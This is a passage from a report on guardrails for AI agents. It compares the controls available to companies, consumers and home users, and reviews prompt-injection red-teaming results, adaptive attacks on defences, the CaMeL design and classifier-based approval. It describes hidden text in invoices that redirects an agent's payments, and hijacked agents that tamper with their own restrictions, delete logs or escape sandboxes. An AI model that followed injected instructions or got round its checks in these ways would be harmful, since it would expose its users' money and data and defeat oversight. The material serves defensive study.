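OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most thoroughly on safety, while Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one of the eight fields. Staufer said in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'* (2026) that nobody outside the very big AI companies evaluates agents in the context where they are actually used. Several of the big companies sell directly to the public, so a household that subscribes to one of their agents may have better-documented protection than a business that builds on a smaller company's platform.

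### Who controls which part of an agent

Staufer and colleagues describe control of an agent as split among the company that makes the model, the company that builds the agent around it, and the person or business that deploys it. Sometimes one company fills most of these roles. OpenAI, for example, makes both the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. But most products in the index run on another company's GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and no developer has much control over the outside tools its agent calls.

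With HubSpot Breeze, the vendor and the customer each control part of the agent. HubSpot supplies the harness, which uses only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. The customer fills in a template to design the agent and decides which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

Suppose Harris Plumbing builds an agent on such a platform to handle billing emails. Hidden text in one email leads the agent to replace the firm's account number in its customer records, and the next invoices direct payments to a thief. The model maker trained the model that the text misled, the platform company built the harness that let the change through, and the firm's office manager allowed the agent to run unattended. The platform company could not have foreseen every use of its product, and the manager could not inspect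 the model. Each could reasonably blame the others, and the customers who paid the thief had no say in these choices.

The researchers warn regulators and buyers against relying on safety reports about the model alone. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which the model maker may never see. Because many agents use the same few models, evaluators can concentrate on those models, but a fault in one could spread to many products at once.

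### Limits of the index and newer evidence

A guardrail may exist even where the survey has no information about it. A company may test its agent and keep the results private, or share them only with paying customers. Only one of the five agents from Chinese developers had a published safety framework, but the researchers, who read documents in English and Mandarin, caution that these developers may follow practices they do not publish. Some documented guardrails may also be ineffective, since nobody checked that they work.

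The index also has little on agents that people run themselves. Seven of the 30 have an open-source framework or harness, but the selection criteria favoured finished products from prominent companies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that drew wide attention in early 2026, is not in the index. People who run such software at home may have no company responsible for their guardrails, and the index cannot show how many set up any.

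The products have changed since 2025, but the index's website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026. The closest newer survey, by Kochar and colleagues, also relied on documentation and did not test whether the controls worked. It covered 30 products from 18 companies, focused mainly on privacy controls, and counted a control if a user, administrator or developer could set it. Of the 28 products to which the question applied, 19 could require approval before an agent acts. Limits on the apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach were available in 21 of 28, but only 11 of 28 had a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state.

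These figures do not show a trend, because the survey includes voice assistants and developer platforms that the index left out. Unlike the index, the survey reports how often a setting's default is public. Kochar and colleagues found the default documented for only 40 per cent of the settings and actions they recorded. Defaults can change quickly. The index lists Claude Code as needing the user's explicit approval to edit files or run commands. By October 2026, it was starting interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions instead of the user.

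## Controls available to organisations and to individuals

Three examples illustrate who can change which settings on an agent. The first is a company with a thousand employees. The second is the woman with the plumber's invoice, who pays for a consumer subscription. The third is her neighbour, who runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a computer at home.

### Prices and minimum purchases

A personal subscription to ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to price comparisons by two software vendors, Beam and Morph. Business plans start at nearly the same price, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* and Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* show. The figures below are US list prices for standard seats.

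| Plan | Price per person per month | Smallest purchase or other condition |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | One person |
| ChatGPT Business | $25, or $20 with annual billing | One seat |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Negotiated | About 150 seats, according to Beam |
| Claude Pro | $20 | One person |
| Claude Team | $25, or $20 with annual billing | Two seats, up to a limit of 150 |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 according to Morph, plus all usage | 20 seats online, 50 through the sales team |
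| Microsoft Agent 365 | $15 | A qualifying business or education subscription |
| Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365 | $99 | None beyond the subscription itself |

Small customers can now buy business plans with fewer seats. OpenAI no longer requires two seats for ChatGPT Business, and Morph reports that Anthropic cut the Team minimum from five seats to two. A sole trader who pays annually can now get ChatGPT Business for the same monthly price as Plus and administer their own single-user workspace.

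The Enterprise plans offer the most detailed records and restrictions, but their minimums are much higher. At Morph's price, 20 seats of Claude Enterprise cost $4,800 a year before usage charges, because the seat fee covers only access, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Both Claude business plans also have "spend" controls, which cap the customer's bill for using Claude but not what an agent may pay a third party, such as a plumber.

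### Approvals, connected apps and records

Of the woman's controls, her control over approvals is closest to the company's. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for a browser extension that every paying customer can use. In "Manually approve", Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will visit, and needs new permission to visit any others. In "Automatically approve", a safety check reviews each action, blocks those it classes as unsafe and sometimes pauses to ask. "Skip all approvals" removes both the questions and the check. She can also give a site lasting permission, withdraw it later and view her permission history.

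The extension should refuse to pay the plumber in any of these modes. Anthropic bars it from making purchases or financial transactions and from carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages. If the ban holds, it protects her money well but leaves the errand she wanted undone. Anthropic does not specify how it enforces the ban. Its list of prohibited actions also includes giving investment advice, which fixed code would struggle to recognise, so enforcing at least part of the list probably depends on the model's training or on classifiers.

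A company can also set limits that its employees cannot loosen. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can set lists of permitted and forbidden websites for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, employees using Cowork, an agent for office work, must by default give new approval in each task for connected tools that can change data, and only an owner can relax that rule.

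OpenAI gives administrators separate settings for who may use a connected app, what the app may do and when ChatGPT must ask first. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, Enterprise and Edu customers can vary access by role, for example by letting only the accounts department use a payment app. Business customers must switch an app on or off for everyone. Enterprise customers can also keep ChatGPT away from certain shared drives, or from emails with a chosen confidentiality label. These restrictions help protect secrets, but the agent would still read the hidden text in a plumber's invoice, because the invoice would carry no such label.

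The gap between organisations and individuals is wider for records. Team and Enterprise owners can collect Cowork's tool calls, the files it read or changed, and whether each approval was manual or automatic, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. Enterprise customers can also retrieve full session transcripts through a beta feature described in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. OpenAI likewise limits its Compliance Platform to Enterprise and Edu customers. The woman has her own conversation and permission history, which would be weaker evidence in a dispute than a full transcript.

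The company's controls have gaps too. The network limits that an owner sets for Cowork do not apply to web search, web fetching or MCP servers, including the Chrome extension. An administrator who permits only a few domains could easily miss that the agent can still reach others. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, it stores the conversation history there, and administrators cannot delete it centrally.

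Vendors often choose stricter defaults for their largest customers:

- Newly added apps generally start switched off in ChatGPT Enterprise, whereas apps are on by default in Business.
- Cowork sessions in Anthropic's cloud start switched off for Enterprise and on for Team.
- Anthropic is making automatic approval the default for new Cowork tasks on Team plans, while most new Enterprise tasks still start with manual approval.

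Small firms, with fewer people to review these settings, have more need of a cautious starting point.

Google offers a similar mix of controls in Chrome. It announced in December 2025 that the browser's agent would ask the user before completing a purchase or signing in with a saved password. Companies can switch the agent off for their staff by policy.

A password manager can add some protection. 1Password for Claude fills in a login directly on the page, so Claude never receives the password or one-time code. A hijacked agent therefore cannot leak the password, although it can still misuse the account once logged in. The user needs a Mac, two 1Password programs, Claude's desktop app and its browser extension.

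### Microsoft's agent management products

Microsoft sells a separate product for managing agents, Agent 365, which gives a company one inventory of its agents and one place to restrict them. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the product's launch in May. It is also extending its Entra identities to agents built on platforms from other companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Security staff can then restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without locking out the employee, a separation that is missing when someone lets an agent use her own login.

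Agent 365 is cheap only for customers who already have the right subscription. From June 1, 2026, a month after launch, Microsoft required large customers to have its E5 plan and small businesses to have Business Premium, according to Topedia's *New licensing prerequisites for Agent 365* (2026). Small businesses also need two add-on security suites to use its functions, although these are not formal prerequisites. The E7 plan, which includes everything, costs $356,400 a year for 300 seats before discounts, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026).

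Every business with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets some controls at no extra cost. According to Microsoft's July licensing FAQ (2026), these include an identity for each agent, an inventory, basic usage figures and the power to block or delete an agent. Limits on an agent's tools, rules against data leaks and automatic blocking of threats require a paid licence. If hidden text led Harris Plumbing's billing agent to change the firm's account number, the free controls would let the owner shut the agent down once somebody noticed, but the controls most likely to prevent the change are among the paid ones.

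For five employees, licences would add $75 a month to the cost of Business Premium and the two suites. The firm might need fewer than five, but the number is hard to work out. Under the FAQ, anyone who delegates their access to an agent needs a licence, as does the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent with its own access. Microsoft admits that customers can only partly see which employees interact with which agents. It also includes audit logs for agent activity in both the free list and the licensed list, so a buyer cannot tell which logs the extra money buys.

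Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* divides the work of running the product among four kinds of administrator, who handle threats, identities, data and the overall inventory. In a firm of five, all four jobs would probably fall to whoever handles the IT. An outside IT company could do them instead. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) lists a feature that lets service providers switch between their customers' accounts and needs no new purchase. According to the same article, most of the agent features Microsoft announced in November need extra licences or admission to an early-access programme.

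The woman cannot buy Agent 365 for her household account, because the qualifying subscriptions are for businesses and educational institutions.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offered its Lockdown Mode guardrail first to organisations and later, without its finer controls, to individuals. It launched on February 13, 2026, for ChatGPT Enterprise and the versions for education, healthcare and teachers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) described the intended users as a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and called the mode unnecessary for most people. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to ChatGPT Business customers who sign up online. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the rollout included the free plan.

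Lockdown Mode targets the last step of an attack in which hidden text causes ChatGPT to collect private information and then send it to the attacker, for example by requesting a web address that contains it. The mode blocks many of the ways ChatGPT could send the information out. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. It cannot fetch images from the web or download files, and code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network. The mode also disables agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from the web. Code enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model's judgement.

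OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says that injections can still reach the model and change its answers. With the mode on, the woman could upload the plumber's invoice and ask which account to pay. The hidden text might still lead ChatGPT to give her the thief's account number, which she would then type into her bank's website herself. The mode also does not change network access in Codex.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the loss of features significant but worth accepting for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT. That seems right for someone who wants to discuss medical records with a chatbot, but Lockdown Mode does not help someone who wants an agent to run errands, because it also turns off the agent.

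Organisations with managed workspaces lose agent mode as well, but they have more choice about what remains. Administrators decide which apps an employee in Lockdown Mode may use, and which actions within each app. For example, they could allow a trusted accounting app and block all others. OpenAI makes that decision for personal and self-serve Business accounts. In June, those users could keep connections that relied on data already copied to OpenAI, but the mode blocked live access and all changes through apps. In December, OpenAI described the mode more loosely, as blocking live access and changes that "conflict with its security protections". OpenAI lists its Finances and shopping-agent features as unavailable, but subscribers may have to try other apps to find out whether they work.

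Turning on Lockdown Mode does not create any new records. Only eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators can use the Compliance Platform to review what apps did. Business customers pay for an administrator's console, but they get the personal version of Lockdown Mode and do not get the Compliance Platform's records.

The company can also enforce the mode by assigning it to a role. An employee in that role regains the blocked functions only when a workspace owner removes her from it. A personal user can switch the mode off for a single chat from the message box. This is convenient, but it also lets someone who is in a hurry, or being coached by a scammer over the phone, remove their own protection in seconds.

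OpenAI's advice about who needs the mode has changed a little. Around the June rollout, OpenAI wrote on its help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* noted. By December, OpenAI described it on the same page as a known security risk. OpenAI also puts "Elevated Risk" labels on certain network features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. These labels don't require an administrator, but they only inform people about a risk and don't limit it.

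### OpenClaw on a home computer

OpenClaw is free software that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The owner chooses the model and can pay for a hosted one or run one at home. Companies mostly treat OpenClaw as something to block, and Microsoft lists blocking it among the functions that require the E5 plan.

In early 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described several built-in controls: lists of allowed and forbidden tools, approval for shell commands, a pairing step before the agent answers an unknown sender, and a command that checks the setup for common mistakes. OpenClaw kept session records as files on the owner's machine. It could also run its tools inside a Docker container, a packaged environment with its own files, but this sandbox was off by default.

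If the neighbour can program, he has more control than the woman in one respect. He can write a payment tool that pays only saved payees and rejects payments above $300, and make it the agent's only route to his money. Most consumer agents do not let their users add such a limit. But he also has to protect the limit. An agent that can run any command under his account may be able to edit the file that contains its restrictions, or delete the record of what it did.

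The user can easily stop OpenClaw while he is at the keyboard, by closing the program or shutting down the computer. If the agent has already passed his access keys to a thief, he also has to cancel each key at the service that issued it. The company can disable many of its agents' identities centrally, and has staff who can do so at night.

### Free sandboxes and filters

Several free tools could narrow the gap between the controls available to individuals and those available to organisations, though some take more skill to use than others. Anthropic compares the sandboxes that work with Claude Code, some of which also work with other agents.

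| Tool | What it limits or checks | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | Shell commands, but not built-in file tools or MCP servers | Turn it on with a command; install extra packages on Linux; use another method on native Windows |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | A whole program and everything it starts | Write a settings file that lists permitted folders and web domains |
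| Docker Sandboxes | An agent inside a small virtual machine | Install it, then decide which files and credentials to let in |
| LlamaFirewall, from Meta | Incoming text, signs of a hijacked goal, and insecure code | Connect a Python library to the harness |
| NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia | Text going in and out, and some tool use | Write rules in configuration files and connect them to the harness |

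Anthropic explains that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. If the agent can reach any website, it can send private files to a stranger. If it can change any file, it may be able to tamper with the system and escape the sandbox.

Users need to know a lot to configure Anthropic's runtime safely. By default it blocks network access and nearly all writing to disk, which is safe, but Claude Code cannot work that way. The neighbour would have to permit his project folder, several of Claude Code's own folders and the domains it needs. Claude Code loads settings from some of those folders, so a hijacked agent could plant a command there that runs outside the sandbox next time. Anthropic tells users to block writing to the paths that hold these settings. On Linux, the runtime lists the files it protects automatically only once, at launch, so the list does not cover a project that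 the agent downloads later.

An individual could get the settings wrong without noticing. If the default settings file is missing, the runtime starts anyway under its built-in restrictions, and Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their own settings loaded. A company can assign the configuration to an engineer and then distribute a tested setup to everyone.

Claude subscribers can run coding tasks in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic supplies the virtual machine and a list of permitted sites, and keeps the user's GitHub login outside the sandbox. This is one of the easiest forms of isolation for an individual to get, but it is meant for people who write software.

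LlamaFirewall and NeMo Guardrails are meant for developers. LlamaFirewall includes a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a second model that checks whether an agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal, and a scanner for insecure code. NeMo Guardrails lets a developer write rules for what a system may accept, do and answer. Neither comes with a rule about bank accounts, so someone who wants to control how an agent pays a plumber would have to write one and make sure that every payment request passes through it.

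A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service would not stop the transfer to the thief either.

### Models with downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's service. The neighbour could connect OpenClaw to such a model running on his own computer, and his email would stay there. With a hosted model, the provider receives his prompts and the files the agent reads, even when the agent runs in a sandbox.

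He would keep whatever caution the developer trained into the weights, although he or anyone else could weaken it with further training. He would lose the protections that run around the model on the provider's servers:

- classifiers that check incoming text or proposed actions;
- monitoring that can detect an attack across many accounts;
- the provider's sandbox for browsing and running code;
- fixes that reach every user at once without anyone installing them.

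An individual who runs a model's weights at home loses the provider's safeguards but can replace some of them. LlamaFirewall's classifier can screen incoming text, and Docker can provide isolation. Monitoring across accounts is much harder to replace, because one household sees only the attacks aimed at it. A business that runs the same weights also loses the provider's safeguards, but it can buy monitoring or rent the model from a cloud company that adds its own safeguards.

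A person who runs OpenClaw with a hosted model keeps some of the provider's protections and loses others. The provider can still screen the text that passes through its service, but OpenClaw's harness opens the web pages and runs the tools. Lockdown Mode would not restrict OpenClaw's browser even if the model came from OpenAI, because it applies to features of OpenAI's own products.

### The three users compared

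The table assumes that the company has an Enterprise plan and Agent 365, and that the neighbour has set up OpenClaw's optional controls.

| Control | Large company | Person on a consumer plan | Person running OpenClaw at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Roles, compulsory approvals and a separate identity for each agent | Approvals and site permissions that she can loosen | Command approvals that he configures; the agent often shares his account |
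| Tool allowlists | Central lists of apps, actions and websites | A choice of apps to connect, and per-action settings in Claude | Lists of allowed and denied tools in a configuration file |
| Sandboxing | The vendor's virtual machines or the company's own, with some settings enforced | The vendor's virtual machines for some tasks | Docker or another sandbox that he installs and maintains |
| Logs | Central, exportable records of many products | Her conversations and permission history | Files that the agent may be able to alter |
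| Data-loss controls | Rules based on labels, drives, apps and websites | Lockdown Mode, without agent mode | Network limits that he writes |
| Emergency stop | Administrators block the agent or withdraw its identity | She stops the task, disconnects apps and logs out devices | He closes the program and cancels its keys |
| Support | Dedicated contacts under some contracts | Help pages and general support | Volunteers and online forums |

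### Missing, difficult and group-only controls

A longer list of controls does not always mean better protection. Single sign-on, role-based access, an inventory of thousands of agents and tools for legal searches solve problems that come with having many employees. The woman has one agent and knows who owns it. If a comparison marks her plan down for lacking these features, it exaggerates the gap in protection.

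Consumer plans lack some controls that would be useful to her. She cannot keep one trusted app fully working in Lockdown Mode, export a complete record of what an agent read, or exclude a class of emails from ChatGPT by label. A complete record would be useful to an individual as well as a group, and vendors can already produce one, as they do for larger plans.

Several controls are available to individuals but hard to use. The neighbour can download a sandbox for free and still give the agent access to the wrong folder. A sole trader can buy two seats on the Claude Team plan, which includes website lists and an activity feed, for $50 a month on monthly billing. But he would need separate software to collect and read the feed. Lack of time and knowledge is a bigger obstacle for him than the price.

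Neither kind of plan suits families well. A daughter might want her father's agent to ask before it sends anything, with a setting that he cannot switch off when a scammer tells him to. She would need administrator control, which personal Lockdown Mode does not provide because each user can turn it off. A Claude Team account would let her block websites and require approval for connected tools that change data, but Anthropic designed the plan for workplaces, and her father would have to use it as a member of her organisation.

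A large company's developers can also build a payment tool with a fixed limit, as the neighbour could, but the woman still depends on her bank or payment service to provide one.

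## Experiments on how well guardrails work

Giving individual users every guardrail that a large company has would make them safer only to the extent that those guardrails withstand attacks. Researchers test this by planting instructions in material that an agent will read and counting how often the agent follows them. The share of attempts that succeed is called the attack success rate. For the same guardrail, it can be close to zero or close to 100 per cent, depending largely on how hard the attackers try.

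### The January 2025 hijacking test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described an early test of this kind in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Its staff attacked an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that resisted hijacking best at the time. The test used AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates office software, travel booking, a messaging app and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, reads text designed to make it do something harmful.

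The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a victim's set-up.

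That model is long out of date, so the 81 per cent figure can't be applied to the agents on sale now. Two other findings are less dated. The staff ran five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one try to 80 per cent after 25. If each try had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked, so in some scenarios the attack must have failed nearly every time. The five tasks also differed greatly in harm, which makes their average hard to interpret. One sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another emailed out the user's largest files, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom.

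### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Later tests drew on far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and made the models break their rules more than 62,000 times. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of cases, against 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. Where the hidden instructions called for a forbidden action, the category closest to an unwanted payment, the rate was 36.8 per cent. (These rates must have a different basis from the raw counts, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4 per cent.)

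In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan, working with the British and American government institutes and several AI developers, ran a competition limited to attacks that use hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, and Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results.

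Some of the fall from 27.1 per cent to single figures may reflect progress, but the second competition required concealment and counted practice attempts in the total, both of which lower the rate.

The comparison between models within the second competition is more solid. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that the models differed sharply, and suggests that such results could help users choose between them. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which could be due to chance. They also reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on every other model. The success rates ranged from 44 to 81 per cent, depending on the model. Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

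People can get protection without an administrator or any settings by choosing a product with a resistant model, and a $20 subscription may include such a model. The woman would need to know which model her agent runs on, and some products choose the model automatically.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the model developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also launched a three-week bounty for attacks on production harnesses. That should be more informative for buyers, because they use a model together with its harness.

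### Results in system cards

Developers now publish their own prompt injection results, and the recent ones are much better. The Decoder, citing the Claude Opus 5 system card, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 2.8 per cent for Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

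OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes a familiar pattern in the older model's results, with low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as the plumber's invoice does.

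A single figure for a model can mislead, because the same model may resist attacks in one setting but not in another. VentureBeat compared the results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th try was still 57.1 per cent. Opus 5's result of zero in the browser is much better than these screen-use figures, though the tests are not the same.

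### Why a fixed test can mislead

A fixed test measures how well a defence resists a list of attacks written in advance. Developers can study the list, and a defence that recognises those particular attacks will score well. A real attacker can learn how the finished defence works, try an attack, see why it failed and change the wording until it succeeds. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

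*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, broke most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. One defence, Spotlighting, uses special marks to separate outside text from the user's request. Another repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks beat these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. In a parallel contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on the other defence.

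*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work by another team, which broke all eight injection defences it examined, and notes that researchers have done little adaptive testing of web-browsing agents.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defence could fail at all. A thief who sends out fake invoices may not use as much. But every subscriber to a consumer agent has much the same product, so a thief can buy a subscription, practise on it in private and send the finished invoice to thousands of people. A company's custom set-up is harder to practise against, although the January 2025 attacks carried over to unfamiliar environments quite well.

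The best recent result for a complete product has the same limitation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 72 scenarios were run ten times each and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, failed 5.83 per cent of the time.

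The test was hard, but the attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model and did not revise them for auto mode. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios, and if each scenario counts once, the limit is about 4 per cent.

In the same test, the Claude models resisted almost all attacks without the classifier or any approval requests. Attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, which left very few for the classifier to stop. The automatic review made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, since attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access.

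### CaMeL, a design for when the model is fooled

Another approach accepts that hidden text will sometimes fool a model, and limits what can follow. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by switching the agent off. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep the agent working. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts. Applied to the request "Pay the plumber's invoice, up to $300", it would work as follows:

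1. A planning model receives the woman's request and a list of tools, but no outside material. It writes a short program: find the plumber's email, extract the account number and amount, and send the payment if the amount is at most $300.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
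3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the account number and amount. It has no tools. Hidden text can make it return a false number but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from the email carries the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

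CaMeL adds labels and policies to the two-model design described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a false account number could pass through. The labels and policies apply Hardy's idea of tying a permission to its purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This policy prevents the thief from getting any money, however he words his text. It also blocks payment to an honest plumber who emails his account number, unless the woman confirms the number herself.

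#### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Several teams have measured this loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) turned on CaMeL's policy checks for a set of banking tasks, and CaMeL completed 18 of 48. Both teams were presenting competing designs, so they had no reason to tune CaMeL. Still, both found a loss, and *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes it to the same cause as in the invoice example, rules so strict that they make many legitimate tasks impossible. User confirmation would recover some of those tasks.

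Tasks fail even without strict policies, because the planning model has to write the whole program before any of the data has been read. Suppose the plumber's email says that a corrected invoice is in a second message. An ordinary agent would open the second message, but CaMeL can open it only if the program already allows for that.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the strongest models lost much less from this restriction than older ones because they were better at writing plans that anticipated problems. One of the researchers was also among CaMeL's original developers. In their tests on five models, with policies switched off, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero without CaMeL, but it might still need the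 design, because these were again fixed attacks and the researchers warn that a stronger, adaptive attacker might do better. CaMeL's guarantee that hidden text cannot add a step holds however the attacker words that text.

The guarantee depends on where the agent's boundary lies. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with CaMeL, and could still leak private data. When one agent put outside text into its request to another, the second agent treated the whole request as trusted. After they sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. If the woman's agent hands the invoice to a bookkeeping firm's agent, both agents would need to keep instructions and data separate, and she controls only her own.

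Agents that work by clicking on a screen are harder still to protect. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model prepare in advance for cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. However, a misleading image on a web page can still send the agent down a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation. Policies do little to prevent this because a click, unlike a request to send money, has no fixed meaning that code could check.

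### How carefully people approve actions

Approval requests are the guardrail that individuals are most likely to have. Anthropic published the most detailed data on them in an August 2026 post, where it also argues for replacing them with a classifier. Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of approval requests. Most requests are harmless and an attentive person would accept them too, so this rate does not by itself show carelessness.

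Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

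The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the 13.6 per cent may be too pessimistic for someone whose own money is at stake. A payment also differs from a command because the woman may remember that she has never paid this account, which a classifier could not work out from the request alone. Anthropic sells the product that the result favours, but the drop within sessions is hard to dismiss and fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warnings about tired users.

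Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch the guardrail off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

The evidence suggests that users are less likely to approve requests carelessly when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may reject many of those plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. A classifier can also handle routine actions and leave a few doubtful ones to the user. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

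In the experiment, adding human review after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through. They might have done better if the classifier had first removed most of the other requests, but the study did not test that arrangement. It also compared people with software rather than different wordings of a request, so it cannot show whether a warning about a new payee would have made the testers check more carefully.

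Data from real use also favours the classifier, though less decisively. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

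### The guardrails compared by link

The rates in the table below show that the guardrails cover some steps from instruction to action better than others. The rates cannot be used to rank the guardrails, because the experiments measured different things.

| Guardrail | Links it protects | Result under test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
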